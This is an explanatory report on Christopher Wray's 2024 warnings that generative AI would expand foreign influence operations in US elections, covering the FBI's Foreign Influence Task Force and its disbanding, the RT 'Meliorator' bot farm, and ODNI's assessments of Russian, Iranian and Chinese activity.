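# Christopher Wray's warnings about AI and foreign influence in the 2024 US elections

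## Who is Christopher Wray, and what was the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force?

Christopher Wray directed the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) from August 2017 to January 2025. Donald Trump nominated him. According to CyberScoop's *DOJ disbands foreign influence task force, limits scope of FARA prosecutions*, Wray stepped down amid reports that Trump planned to fire him on returning to office. The FBI is a police force and an intelligence agency, and one of its jobs is to catch foreign governments that secretly manipulate American politics. Early in 2024, Wray warned that generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) would draw more governments, including less skilled ones, into such manipulation.

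Wray had been working on foreign influence since his first months as FBI director, when he set up the Foreign Influence Task Force. The new attorney general, Pam Bondi, ordered the unit disbanded in February 2025, a few weeks after he left office.

### Influence and interference

The fullest public account of the task force is *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice's Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024), a review by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. It reproduces the FBI's definition of foreign malign influence as "subversive, covert (or undeclared), coercive, or criminal activities" by which foreign governments, non-state actors or their proxies try to sow division, undermine democratic institutions or steer policy in their favor. Secrecy or coercion distinguishes this from ordinary diplomacy, such as a foreign ambassador signing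 an opinion article. The FBI investigates activities such as a foreign government covertly planting the same article in an American newspaper.

US intelligence agencies use "election interference" more narrowly, to mean efforts to degrade or disrupt the holding of the election itself, such as tampering with ballots, voter registration or the count. *Election Security Claims* (2026), a July 2026 memo to reporters from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, says people regularly confuse interference with influence and conclude that foreign propaganda means altered votes. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and the memo is partisan, but it is built around quotations from official assessments. Officials also use the terms loosely. The inspector general, for example, often writes of Russian "interference" in 2016 when he means the whole campaign, including propaganda.

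The FBI created the task force in response to that campaign. According to CyberScoop, Russian intelligence hacked the Democratic National Committee's email, probed election systems, funded protests inside the United States and ran influence operations on social media. Much of the social media work came from the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg. The Senate Intelligence Committee, then under Republican leadership, investigated for more than three years and interviewed hundreds of witnesses. It saw no indications that anyone had changed votes, manipulated vote-counting systems, or altered or deleted voter registration data.

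According to Warner's office, the intelligence agencies reported that in 2020 Russia worked to denigrate Joe Biden and support Trump, Iran worked to undercut Trump, and China considered trying to change the outcome but decided against it. The National Intelligence Officer for Cyber dissented on China and thought it may have made some modest efforts to influence the race, but agreed that nothing suggested it had tried to interfere with the election process. The agencies agreed unanimously that they had no indications that any foreign actor had attempted to alter a technical aspect of the voting.

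These findings concern election infrastructure and cannot show whether a Russian post changed a voter's mind, which is much harder to measure.

### How the task force worked

Wray created the task force in the autumn of 2017 inside the FBI's Counterintelligence Division, with staff experienced in counterintelligence, cyber and criminal investigation. At first it dealt only with Russia. After the 2018 midterms, the FBI expanded it to cover China, Iran and other adversaries as well. According to the inspector general, elections were only a small part of its workload from then on. Its managers at headquarters oversaw cases that agents ran from the FBI's 56 field offices.

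In a 2018 speech, Wray described three kinds of work: investigating foreign campaigns, sharing information quickly with other agencies and with state and local officials, and cooperating with technology companies. The cooperation with companies was new, and it later caused most of the problems.

Before 2016, the FBI had talked to social media companies mainly about fraud, terrorism and crimes against children. When it began to discuss foreign propaganda with them, the companies complained that it was offering classified information, which few of their employees had the clearance to read, and that it seemed to want information without giving any. So in 2018 the FBI gave several companies unclassified identifiers (internet addresses, account handles, email addresses) that it knew belonged to foreign operatives, and asked for nothing in return.

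This grew into a routine, which the inspector general describes. Another intelligence agency would learn that certain accounts belonged to, for example, Iranian operatives. Its staff, some of whom worked in FBI offices, would edit the intelligence to hide its sources, and the FBI would pass the result to the company. The company could then check whether the accounts broke its own rules, such as those against fake identities. If it found more, it could ask the FBI for a court order before handing anything over, and what it handed over could start the process again. From the end of 2018, the FBI also held quarterly meetings with some companies individually. In the three months before the November 2020 election, it held 29 meetings with 13 companies.

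The clearest case came that autumn, when two Iranians broke into a state's voter website, used the data they stole to send threatening messages to American voters, and made a video that posed as the work of the Proud Boys, a far-right American group. The FBI obtained technical details that identified the video and gave them to the platform hosting it, which took it down. Wray and the director of national intelligence then told the public who was behind the threats, and prosecutors later charged both men. The operation involved hacking, but its purpose was to frighten voters, which is consistent with the finding that nobody tried to alter the vote.

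The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, also worked on foreign influence in elections. ODNI's *Election Security* describes the office as the bridge between collecting intelligence abroad and acting on it at home. Under a 2019 framework, an agency that spotted a foreign campaign against an election had to report it to a group that ODNI convened, which weighed whether to tell the victims or the public. ODNI also housed the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress created in 2019 to bring together analysis of foreign influence. The center opened in 2022.

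The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, was the states' main federal partner in protecting election systems. It warned local officials of threats, showed them how to protect polling places and rehearsed emergencies with them, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025). By 2024, its work on disinformation consisted mostly of promoting state and local officials as the people to trust about voting, CyberScoop reported. The FBI's role was to investigate. The task force's section chief said the FBI was the only intelligence agency that could follow up with a platform by serving it with legal demands.

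In January 2020, years before Wray's 2024 speeches, the FBI circulated a report to businesses warning that foreign actors could use deepfakes to help candidates they favoured or hurt those they feared. Deepfakes are realistic recordings and images, made or altered with AI, of things people never said or did.

### The fight over contact with the platforms

Critics argued that the FBI was doing more than passing on information. They said a company that gets a list of accounts from a federal law enforcement agency will feel pressure to remove them, and that the First Amendment forbids the government to silence lawful speech through a third party. Foreign operatives abroad do not have this protection, but the task force's unit chiefs told the inspector general that foreign campaigns often amplify what Americans are already saying. An effort aimed at foreign operatives can therefore easily affect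 Americans' speech too.

Missouri, Louisiana and other plaintiffs took the argument to court and won much of it in 2023. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit found that FBI officials had likely coerced platforms into moderating content. The judges reasoned that the bureau has some authority over the platforms, so a takedown request from it can reasonably be read as coercive, though they did not find the FBI's messages plainly threatening in tone. The Justice Department disagreed with the ruling. The FBI had already stopped its regular meetings with the companies in mid-2023 because of the lawsuit.

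On 26 June 2024, the Supreme Court threw out the lower-court rulings in *Murthy v. Missouri* by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case (Fortune, 2024). MSBA's *Murthy v. Missouri A Case of Standing* points out that the Court did not decide the merits, so the ruling removed a legal threat to the FBI without settling whether it had acted lawfully. Fitzhenry and von Spakovsky (2024), in *Americans' Right to Speak Suffers a Body Blow From Supreme Court*, still described the government's conduct as "coordinated censorship of dissenting views".

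The accusation in the House of Representatives was broader. A subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government, led by the Republican Jim Jordan, investigated federal agencies, universities and companies that had worked on false claims online. Its supporters came to call them a single censorship apparatus directed at conservatives. DiResta and Jurecic (2025), the source of this summary, are critics who call the charges baseless in *The Rise and Fall of America's Response to Foreign Election Meddling*. DiResta has a stake in the matter because she worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the research groups under attack. Still, she and Jurecic concede that there are legitimate questions about how far government should go here, that officials sometimes misidentified foreign operations, and that people sometimes exaggerated the threat.

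The inspector general records that Wray publicly called strong relationships with private companies a pillar of the FBI's approach. A section chief said Wray believed the FBI had a duty to tell companies when foreign actors misused their platforms. Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco defended the practice in similar terms in August 2024. In remarks that the Associated Press (2024) previewed, she said the Justice Department would supply intelligence and the companies would decide what to do with it.

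The evidence partly supports that defence. The inspector general's staff read the FBI's exchanges with the companies from August to early November 2020. They found that one company told the FBI it had taken no action on what it received, and another removed some accounts but kept others that had broken no rule. Companies that feared the FBI are unlikely to have answered like that. Officials also often said they targeted foreign actors, not content, but this was only mostly true. On 13 October 2020, for example, the FBI sent six companies a batch of documents that included hashtags it expected Iranian operatives to use, and an American could have used the same hashtags.

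The review covers only three months, relies on the FBI's word that the records were complete, and leaves out the allegations in the lawsuit, so I would not treat it as clearing the FBI.

The critics had the stronger argument about rules. Until February 2024, the month of Wray's speeches in Munich and Virginia, neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had a specific policy on sharing information about foreign malign influence with social media companies. The procedure they then adopted requires a finding that the material is foreign malign influence, a supervisor's approval, and standard wording in every disclosure to address the First Amendment risk. The procedure is classified. The inspector general asked the department to find a way to explain it to the public and to write a strategy for dealing with the platforms. Both recommendations were still open on 30 September 2024, according to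 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

### Bondi's order, and what is left

Bondi closed the task force on 5 February 2025, her first day in office. The order was on the fourth page of one of 14 policy memos, NBC Connecticut reported. Her stated reasons were to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and to "end risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". The memo included no example of an abuse. In the same memo, she told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to cases resembling traditional espionage. The act requires people working for foreign governments to disclose that work.

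CISA meanwhile put on leave its staff who worked on foreign disinformation, along with ten regional election security advisers, according to NPR's *Efforts to fight foreign influence and protect elections in question under Trump*. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had told senators that the agency was "far off mission".

Objections came quickly. Kathy Boockvar, who once ran Pennsylvania's elections, told NPR that the cuts were a gift to Russia, China and Iran, and that the task force's members had been a "tremendous support" to those securing state and local elections. Suzanne Spaulding, a former cyber chief at Homeland Security, worried in Newsday that the country was dismantling its defences while its adversaries improved. In March a group of senators, none of them Republicans, wrote to Bondi asking who would take over the work (Office of Senator Hirono, 2025). DiResta and Jurecic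 pointed out that the inspector general had recommended improving the effort, not ending it, and that the task force, CISA and the law creating ODNI's centre all dated from Trump's first term. Timothy Haugh, whom Trump had fired as head of the National Security Agency, also credited that first administration with building the defences when he spoke to CNN (2026).

No successor at the FBI has been reported since then. The bureau does have an "election executive", who invited state officials to a call in February 2026. When a reporter asked what the post involved, the White House said only that it was not new, according to AlterNet's *FBI stays mum on 'election executive' position*. Field offices can still open cases, but with fewer people. Raw Story's *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026) reports second-hand that counterintelligence squads in many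 of them are down to as little as half strength.

ODNI has kept more of its election-threat work. In 2025 it moved much of the Foreign Malign Influence Center's work to two other offices, arguing that the old arrangement raised constitutional concerns about coordination with social media companies. By May 2026 it had named Dave Mastro and James Cangialosi to jointly lead its work on election threats, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026). A spokesperson said ODNI's briefings matched those of earlier election years. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) disputed this in July, saying they had received one briefing, for staff. Access may have improved by the autumn. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Warner and his House counterpart, Jim Himes,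 described better access under a new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton.

In August 2026, CISA was still offering states security assessments on request, PBS reported, though it had lost about a third of its workforce. Two days before the November midterms, Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) quoted CNN's finding that federal channels for alerting election officials to foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016. CNN based this on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts. Intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts to influence voters.

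## What did Wray warn that AI would change, and where did he say it?

Wray publicly expressed concern about AI a year before he connected it to the 2024 election. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 19 January 2023, he said he was "deeply concerned" about the Chinese government's AI programme. Tucker reported in *FBI chief is 'deeply concerned' by China's A.I. program* (2023) that Wray said China had built the programme on stolen data and intellectual property, and that it could use AI to hack and steal more and to repress dissidents at home and abroad. Wray said each new AI capability first made him think "Wow, we can do that?" and then "Oh god, they can do that." Tucker's report does not mention elections.

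### Fordham, January 2024

Wray discussed elections a year later, at a cybersecurity conference at Fordham University in New York on 9 January 2024. He gave two joint interviews that day with General Paul Nakasone, who ran the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. One was on stage with Mary Louise Kelly of NPR and the other was for CNBC.

Wray's best-known line comes from the stage interview. According to the NPR transcript on the site of WCBE, a public radio station, he said AI was most dangerous for now in raising "JV criminal actors or foreign actors" to varsity level. In American school sports, the varsity is the first team and the junior varsity, or JV, is the reserve team. Wray worried more about the day when AI would also help "black belt" adversaries. The Record's *FBI Director* quotes him as saying "political actors" instead of "criminal actors", which makes the remark sound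 as if it were about elections. The transcript is probably right, because Wray made the same comparison about cyberattacks in the other interview, which CNBC (2024) transcribed.

Wray was more measured about AI and elections. He told CNBC that disinformation had been around for decades and that social media had made it more effective. He described AI as the next step, which would let foreign operatives create more credible fake personas, write more sophisticated false messages and manufacture evidence that was harder to recognise as phony. He called generative AI "a significant amplifier" of existing threats rather than a threat in its own right, though he added that this probably understated it.

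Wray also said that since 2018 more governments had wanted to interfere in American elections, or at least influence them, after seeing what Russia, China and Iran had done, according to The Record. He would not name the additional governments. He thought the war in Ukraine had, if anything, made Russia more eager to shape American opinion, Fordham University reported, because US policy on Ukraine mattered so much to the invasion.

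Wray said that none of this had materially threatened the vote count. He was more concerned that foreign governments could cause chaos by making people doubt a sound election, and that voters who doubted their ballots would count might feel that voting was futile. He also said that American defences had improved as the threat grew.

### Munich, February 2024

Press reports of Wray's speech in Munich on 15 February 2024 are mostly about Chinese hackers inside American infrastructure. People often mistakenly cite that speech as the source of his main warning about AI and the election.

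Fox News covered Wray's speech at the Munich Cyber Security Conference. He said China was placing "offensive weapons within our critical infrastructure", ready for use whenever Beijing chose, and that this activity had reached "something closer to a fever pitch". His main example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had hidden inside American communications, energy and water networks. The Fox report includes no quotes from him on AI or elections.

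The Washington Times (2024) covers both AI and election interference, but separately. Wray said Beijing was increasingly using AI to magnify its hacking operations and was stealing AI technology. Election interference appears in a list of Chinese methods, along with spying, economic espionage, malign influence operations and the intimidation of critics abroad. The newspaper attributes the list to "U.S. investigators", so it is unclear whether the words were Wray's. China's foreign ministry called his accusations groundless.

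Wray stayed on for the larger Munich Security Conference and spoke to reporters that Sunday. In the Financial Times account, reprinted as Today in the Markets' *FBI warns Chinese malware could threaten critical US infrastructure*, he said AI would be a "force multiplier" for Chinese espionage and "malign operations". The Wall Street Journal's *FBI Director Says China Cyberattacks on U.S. Infrastructure Now at Unprecedented Scale* (2024) quotes him as saying that the phrase was "not really enough". He gave the example of machine translation, which had helped Chinese operatives recruit sources more plausibly, steal secrets and process the information they collected more quickly. The Journal reports this as a remark about spying, though good translation would also help propagandists. A separate interview from the same weekend, published in edited form as The Record's *FBI Director Wray talks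 takedown operations, nation-state hackers, and growing threats*, is about hacking.

People may have confused Wray's speech with an announcement that technology companies made at the Munich Security Conference the next day. On 16 February, Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok presented an accord on election deepfakes, which twelve other companies, including X, also signed. The accord covered AI-made images, audio and video that deceptively imitate candidates or election officials, or that mislead people about how to vote.

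The accord's signatories promised "reasonable precautions". O'Brien and Swenson reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) that the companies would try to detect and label deepfakes, share methods with one another and respond proportionately when fakes began to spread, but did not commit to banning or removing them. O'Brien and Swenson called the accord "largely symbolic", and Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, had not signed it. Still, the accord was close to what Wray had asked for at Fordham, where he said AI companies should help to detect deepfakes.

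Wray may have raised AI and elections in Munich without the press reporting it. Journalists quoted only parts of what he said, and he told them he had discussed AI with many partners there. Their reports still show how they understood his message at the time.

### McLean, two weeks later

The election warning that people usually have in mind comes from a speech Wray gave on 29 February 2024 in McLean, Virginia, at a breakfast held by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a nonprofit group for the intelligence profession. Nearly 300 people attended, according to INSA's *Packed House for our FBI Leadership Breakfast!* (2024). Much of the speech was about the FBI's place among the intelligence agencies and its new five-year intelligence strategy.

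Wray said voters would face "more adversaries, moving at a faster pace, and enabled by new technology", as quoted in Matishak's *US facing unprecedented election threats 'enabled by new technology,' FBI director says*. He said advances in generative AI were "lowering the barrier to entry" for both more and less sophisticated adversaries, and were making foreign influence "more realistic and more difficult to detect".

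That gives five claims to check against what happened in 2024:

1. More foreign adversaries would take part.
2. They would move faster.
3. AI would lower the barrier to entry.
4. AI would make their material more realistic.
5. AI would make their operations harder to detect.

The first claim, that there would be more adversaries, depends least on AI. Lyngaas (2024), in *AI will allow more foreign influence operations in 2024 election*, reported that the increase would be "thanks to" AI and other advances, but that is not quite what Wray said. At Fordham he had given a different reason, that other governments had watched Russia, China and Iran and wanted to do the same. Cheap AI tools would presumably help a newcomer, and in McLean he did mention players "both old and new", but he again named no new country in the remarks that reporters quoted. Confirming the claim would require identifying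 governments that joined in for 2024.

"A faster pace" is the vaguest of the five. Wray gave no baseline and did not say whether he meant writing propaganda, spreading it or reacting to the news. The likely reasoning is that a chatbot can draft in seconds a post that takes a person several minutes. At the same event, he also said that sophisticated hackers were using AI to increase "the speed and scale of their efforts", according to Defense One's *FBI* (2024).

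Wray's main warning was that AI lowers the barrier to entry for foreign influence operations. A government that wants to pose as American voters needs fluent English, believable profiles and a steady supply of pictures and posts. Producing these used to take skilled people, but generative AI does much of the work cheaply. Wray told the McLean audience that AI was turning "mediocre bad guys" into intermediate ones. He was talking about cyber criminals, but the same reasoning applies to foreign influence operations.

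Lee Foster, who tracks foreign influence operations and co-founded the security firm Aspect Labs, raised a good objection to this warning. He told CNN (2024) in May that the groups behind such operations had rarely struggled to create content. He said their problem was getting it in front of enough of the right people, which AI had not solved, and he saw no evidence that AI had made their campaigns more effective. A former senior US official told CNN that Chinese operatives also had trouble understanding which issues divide Americans. Neither point contradicts Wray, who said AI made it easier to take part but did not say it made campaigns more likely to succeed. If Foster is right, though, making it easier to take part matters much less than Wray's warning suggests.

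CNN reported that Chinese and Iranian operatives had prepared deepfakes before the 2020 election but never released them. Some officials who saw the intelligence were unimpressed, and the former senior official said of the technology, "I don't think it was that good." He thought a government also had to be willing to take risks, and that Iran probably was and China was not. By 2024 the tools were far better and easier to use, which reduced the technical obstacle but would not make a government more willing to take risks.

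The fifth claim, that AI would make detection harder, covers both telling that a recording is fake and working out who made it. Wray was fairly hopeful about spotting fakes, saying at Fordham that AI was in some ways "quite good at detecting AI". Working out who made a recording matters more to the FBI, which, as Wray told CNBC, is "not the truth police" and concentrates on foreign sources.

In December 2023, the second-ranking officials of the FBI, the CIA and the departments of Justice and Homeland Security met in the White House Situation Room for an exercise. In the scenario, Chinese operatives had made an AI-generated video of a Senate candidate destroying ballots. Lyngaas reports in *Biden officials confront limits of federal response in exercise* that the group spent nearly an hour discussing how to respond, including whether to tell the public if they were unsure that China was behind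 the video.

The federal officials in the exercise preferred to let state election officials speak publicly, and none offered to have their own agency take the lead in telling the public that the video was fake. They worried that a federal statement might spread the video further or look like an attempt to sway the election, and many voters did not trust the federal government. One official said they were all "tied up in knots". The difficulty was only partly technical, because officials would have been unsure what they could say even about a video that experts could recognise as fake.

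### What Wray did not claim

Wray repeatedly distinguished the vote count, which he thought was safe, from public confidence in it. He did not predict that AI would change votes or decide the election, and he did not say the defenders were losing. In McLean he said that partnerships across government and the private sector were "better than ever".

Wray gave no numbers for any of the five claims and, as reported, named no particular operation, tool or target in the passage on AI. This is a little odd, because he said in the same speech that intelligence professionals should describe threats in "specific, evidence-based ways" so that the public would know what to look for, as Tucker reported in *The U.S. is bracing for complex threats to 2024 elections* (2024). He may have been holding back classified details.

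### The FBI's warnings that spring

The FBI got more specific in April 2024 in *Securing Election Infrastructure Against the Tactics of Foreign Malign Influence Operations*, a guide for election officials that it wrote with CISA and ODNI. The guide describes six main tactics, including fake news sites, cloned voices, leaks of hacked documents and payments to influencers. The agencies wrote that many of the tactics were old, but that generative AI had made it "much easier and cheaper" to produce and spread convincing material, and had made cloned voices more believable and harder to detect. This is close to Wray's third, fourth and fifth claims.

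The examples are thinner than the warning. Of the eleven that the guide highlights under those tactics, only three involve material that was, or appeared to be, made with AI:

- Pro-Chinese operatives had used AI-generated news anchors.
- A fake recording of a Slovak party leader discussing vote rigging had spread two days before the 2023 election there.
- A false image of an explosion at the Pentagon had briefly moved the US stock market in May 2023, and Russian state media had amplified it.

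None of the three was aimed at an American election, and the guide does not identify a foreign government as the maker of either the Slovak recording or the Pentagon image.

The advice was for election offices to train staff to handle suspected AI fakes, agree on "safe words" so that employees could check who was calling, and consider watermarking their own material. Officials could also make their personal social media accounts private, which would give an impersonator fewer pictures and recordings to use. Joseph Rothrock, the acting head of the FBI's Counterintelligence Division, said in CISA's press release that the bureau's strategy "starts with awareness and collaboration".

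On 9 May, senior FBI officials briefed reporters on condition of anonymity. One of them said AI lowered the barrier to entry and also let sophisticated governments "scale their operations" beyond anything seen before, according to The Hill's *FBI warns of efforts by China, Russia, Iran to influence election*. In McLean, Wray had also mentioned the stronger adversaries, but the official emphasized them much more.

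News organisations differed on how much foreign operations were already using AI. The Hill reported the bureau as saying that AI tools were an undercurrent in many of them. The Associated Press story in The Columbian more cautiously reported that foreign adversaries could use AI to interfere, and that the technology was an area "that's probably going to see growth over the coming years". The official's two examples in that story were the Slovak recording and the New Hampshire robocall that imitated Joe Biden, which an American political consultant had commissioned.

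Most of the briefing was about older concerns. The officials wondered whether the war in Ukraine would be an "animating event for the Russians", Lyngaas reported in *FBI watching if US support for Ukraine will spur Russian risk taking*. They said Moscow probably saw state and local government networks as legitimate targets for spying, and they expected China to keep trying to divide Americans. Russia, Iran and China worried the FBI most, according to the fuller Associated Press text in the Dayton Daily News.

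Six days later, Larissa Knapp, an executive assistant director of the FBI, named the same three countries to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Knapp (2024) wrote in *Statement of Larissa L. Knapp* that AI had helped weaker adversaries by making fake accounts and media easier to create, and had given stronger ones more scale and efficiency. She did not identify any of the additional countries that Wray had mentioned since January. She wrote that it was too early in the election cycle to see the full impact of the threats she described, which also included threats of violence against election workers.

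## What did Russia, Iran and China do with AI during the 2024 campaign?

On 9 July 2024, just over four months after Wray spoke in McLean, the Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian bot farm, software that creates and runs many false social media personas. Investigators had seized two domains and searched 968 accounts on X. Wray called the action "a first" against a Russian-sponsored bot farm enhanced with generative AI. American agencies published a good deal about how the software worked, so the case is useful for understanding what a foreign government gained from AI.

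### The RT bot farm

RT, Russia's state-run news network, wanted ways to reach people beyond television. In early 2022, one of its deputy editors-in-chief led the development of the software. Others on the project began buying infrastructure for it that April, hiding their names and their location in Russia. A year later, an officer of the FSB, the security service that succeeded the KGB, set up what the Justice Department calls a private intelligence organisation, with the Kremlin's approval and funding. Its members, who included RT employees, had access to the bot farm. According to Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network*, which draws on the FBI's affidavit, the FSB hid its role from RT.

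The software was called Meliorator. *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory the FBI wrote with Dutch and Canadian agencies, explains how it worked. The control panel had one tab for "souls", the false identities, and another for "thoughts", the actions an identity could take, such as liking, reposting or commenting. An operator chose a type of persona, and the software filled in whatever the operator left blank, including a location, a biography and political views.

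Each persona then needed an account on X, which verifies new accounts by emailing a code. The operators obtained two domains, mlrtr.com and otanmail.com, from an American provider and used them to run their own email servers, so they could create email addresses at will. When X sent a code, the software read it from the server and returned it automatically. The software also connected each persona through an internet address that matched its supposed location. The bots mostly followed accounts with more than 100,000 followers, which helped the bots blend in, and they generally avoided answering private messages.

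None of those steps requires generative AI. According to the FBI's description, AI contributed mainly to the bots' profiles. The busiest bots had complete profiles with AI-generated photos. The FBI wrote that the software got photos and biographical details from Faker, a free tool that programmers ordinarily use to fill test databases with invented names and addresses. Faker does not normally use generative AI, so it is hard to say how much of a persona AI supplied.

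The bots that looked most legitimate to the FBI had no ties to AI. The developers built them from data collected by a web crawler and other sources, and used them to amplify other accounts' posts. Other bots had nearly empty profiles and mostly "liked" content.

Wray said Russia meant to use the bot farm to spread "AI-generated foreign disinformation". The FBI wrote that the software could tailor a message's topic and framing to the persona, but gave no example of a post that AI had written. The Justice Department's four sample posts all share videos, three of which show Vladimir Putin speaking.

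The samples date from October and November 2023, a year before the election, and mostly concern Ukraine. For example, a supposed resident of Minneapolis posted Putin's claim that parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania were "gifts" from the Russian forces that had liberated them. Talking Points Memo reported that the account had 23 followers. In the only sample related to the campaign, a fake American constituent replied to a candidate for federal office with a video of Putin justifying the war.

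Four posts are a tiny sample from 968 accounts, and other posts may have dealt with the election. But Wray's statement was about undermining Ukraine and shaping "geopolitical narratives", and did not mention the vote. The link to the election came in September. TimesLIVE's *Russia produced most AI content to sway presidential vote* (2024) reports that when reporters asked an ODNI official how Russia was spreading its AI content, the official pointed to the July announcement about the bot farm. The bot farm had been out of action for two months by then.

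The FBI traced the network through email addresses, which bears on Wray's claim that AI would make foreign operations harder to detect. Another American agency tipped the bureau off about the RT employees. The FBI then got the suspect accounts' email addresses from X, found out who had bought the domains behind them, and followed a chain of recovery email addresses to a phone number belonging to one of the employees. Convincing AI photos would not have protected the operators from this kind of tracing. On 27 June a federal court in Arizona ordered the company that had registered the domains to redirect them to FBI servers, CyberScoop reported. X had already suspended many of the accounts on its own, and it then suspended the rest.

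### ODNI's account of the three countries

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) is the fullest official comparison, published on 23 September, about six weeks before the election. It said that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of foreign influence operations but that analysts had not seen it "revolutionize" them. Connecticut Public (2024) quoted an official who told reporters that "information operations are the threat, and AI is an enabler".

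Russia had made the most AI content about the election, including text, images, audio and video. Some of it was about prominent Americans, and some played on divisive issues such as immigration. It fitted Russia's wider effort to help Trump and damage Kamala Harris, who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate. ODNI gave no figure for the volume and said that Russia had released and spread the material to varying extents, so some of what the analysts counted may have reached few voters or none.

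Iran used AI to help write social media posts and false articles for websites that posed as news outlets. The material, in English and Spanish, targeted voters across the political spectrum and covered subjects such as the candidates and the war in Gaza. Iran wanted Harris to win, according to ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024). An ODNI official said in The Hill's *US adversaries using AI to enhance disinformation effort ahead of election* that the technology helps Iran "overcome various language barriers". This is close to what Wray meant by a lower barrier to entry, although Iran was not new to influence operations.

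China was using AI to improve its image around the world and to aggravate disputes among Americans, but not in any specific operation to change an election result. Pro-China accounts had used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion.

In its early October update, ODNI wrote that China was nonetheless trying to influence congressional races, opposing candidates of either party whom it saw as a threat to its interests, especially over Taiwan, while staying out of the presidential race. Either China worked on those congressional races without AI, or ODNI had not seen it using any. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) contains one ambiguous hint. It reports that Chinese government bodies had worked with a technology company to "more efficiently create content" for local audiences, which sounds like AI, though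 the analysts did not use the word.

Wray had claimed that more adversaries would take part, and ODNI also reported on countries beyond the main three. In September it said "a number of countries" were considering activities that tested the boundaries of election influence, such as lobbying politicians to win favour. In October it said Cuba had almost certainly considered efforts aimed at some candidates. Cuba had done this in earlier elections too. ODNI did not connect Cuba's plans to AI.

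### Three conditions for the risk

The September update also set out what would make foreign AI content dangerous. ODNI wrote that the risk depended on whether foreign actors could do three things:

- get past the restrictions built into many AI tools, and stay undetected
- develop sophisticated models of their own
- target and distribute the material strategically.

An official told reporters that foreign actors were "behind in each of these three areas", according to The Washington Times (2024).

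Iran had already run into trouble with the restrictions. In August, OpenAI banned accounts linked to an Iranian operation that was partly meant to produce content about the election, according to NBC News' *Russia, Iran and China are using AI in election interference efforts*. When a government relies on an American company's chatbot, the company may notice what it is doing. ODNI did not discuss models that anyone can download and run privately. By 2024, these offered a way around such restrictions without the expense of developing a model.

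Lee Foster had pointed in May to the difficulty of getting material seen, and better models do little about it. ODNI listed some ways operatives might try to get material seen, including passing it through prominent people, publishing it on false news sites and presenting it as a leak.

### Operations that needed little or no AI

Several of the best-known foreign operations of the campaign used much older techniques. In one Russian video, a woman claimed that Harris had hit her with a car in 2011 and driven off. Russian operatives staged the video rather than deepfaking it, the ODNI official said, and there is no evidence that the accident happened. Microsoft researchers cited by KRDO said the operatives promoted the story through a website that posed as a San Francisco news outlet. Another Russian video used actors to show Harris supporters attacking someone at a Trump rally.

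Russian operatives also altered recordings of Harris's speeches, but it is less clear how. ODNI mentioned the recordings in a passage about both "less sophisticated means" and the use of AI to enhance material instead of generating it, and did not say which applied.

In Iran's most serious operation, hackers stole private material from Trump's campaign and, in late June and early July, emailed excerpts to people then connected with Biden's campaign. In a joint statement with the FBI and CISA on 18 September, ODNI (2024) said it had no information that any of the recipients replied. The hackers also kept sending stolen material to American news organisations. The statement does not mention AI. The operation depended on the documents being real, so generating false ones would have defeated its purpose.

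Some operations relied on recruiting Americans. In a memo that ODNI (2024) declassified on 16 October, analysts reported that a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had tried in January to recruit an American to organise protests. Iran's intelligence ministry had offered another American travel money to attend a pro-Palestinian demonstration.

In the last two weeks of the campaign, ODNI, the FBI and CISA put out a run of joint statements about false Russian videos:

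- On 25 October, ODNI (2024) and its partners attributed a video of someone ripping up ballots in Pennsylvania.
- On 1 November, ODNI (2024) and its partners attributed a video of supposed Haitian immigrants voting illegally in Georgia, and another accusing someone associated with the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an entertainer.
- On 4 November, ODNI (2024) and its partners attributed a false interview about election fraud in Arizona, along with an article claiming that officials across the swing states were planning to rig the vote.

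The agencies said that Russian operatives had "manufactured" all four videos. That could mean a scene with actors, an edited recording or a deepfake, and the agencies did not mention AI in any of their three statements. ODNI had been quick to identify AI in September, so its silence here is weak evidence that people acted these scenes out. The evidence is weak because the statements are short and the agencies may not have known how the videos were made, or may not have wanted to reveal what they knew.

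The agencies at least responded faster than the December 2023 Situation Room exercise had suggested they would. The 20-second Georgia video began to circulate on X on a Thursday afternoon, and federal officials blamed Russia the next day, according to ABC News' *US officials say video falsely depicting voter fraud in Georgia*. They also had help from state and local officials. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called the video "obviously fake", RFE/RL reported, and local officials in Pennsylvania had debunked the ballot video before the federal statement came out.

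ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) reported that Russian operatives had also made false content accusing the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, Tim Walz, of illegal activity earlier in his career. Analysts had examined the files and found "several indicators of manipulation", but they did not explain what the indicators were or say whether AI was involved.

### The FBI's notice and the sanctions

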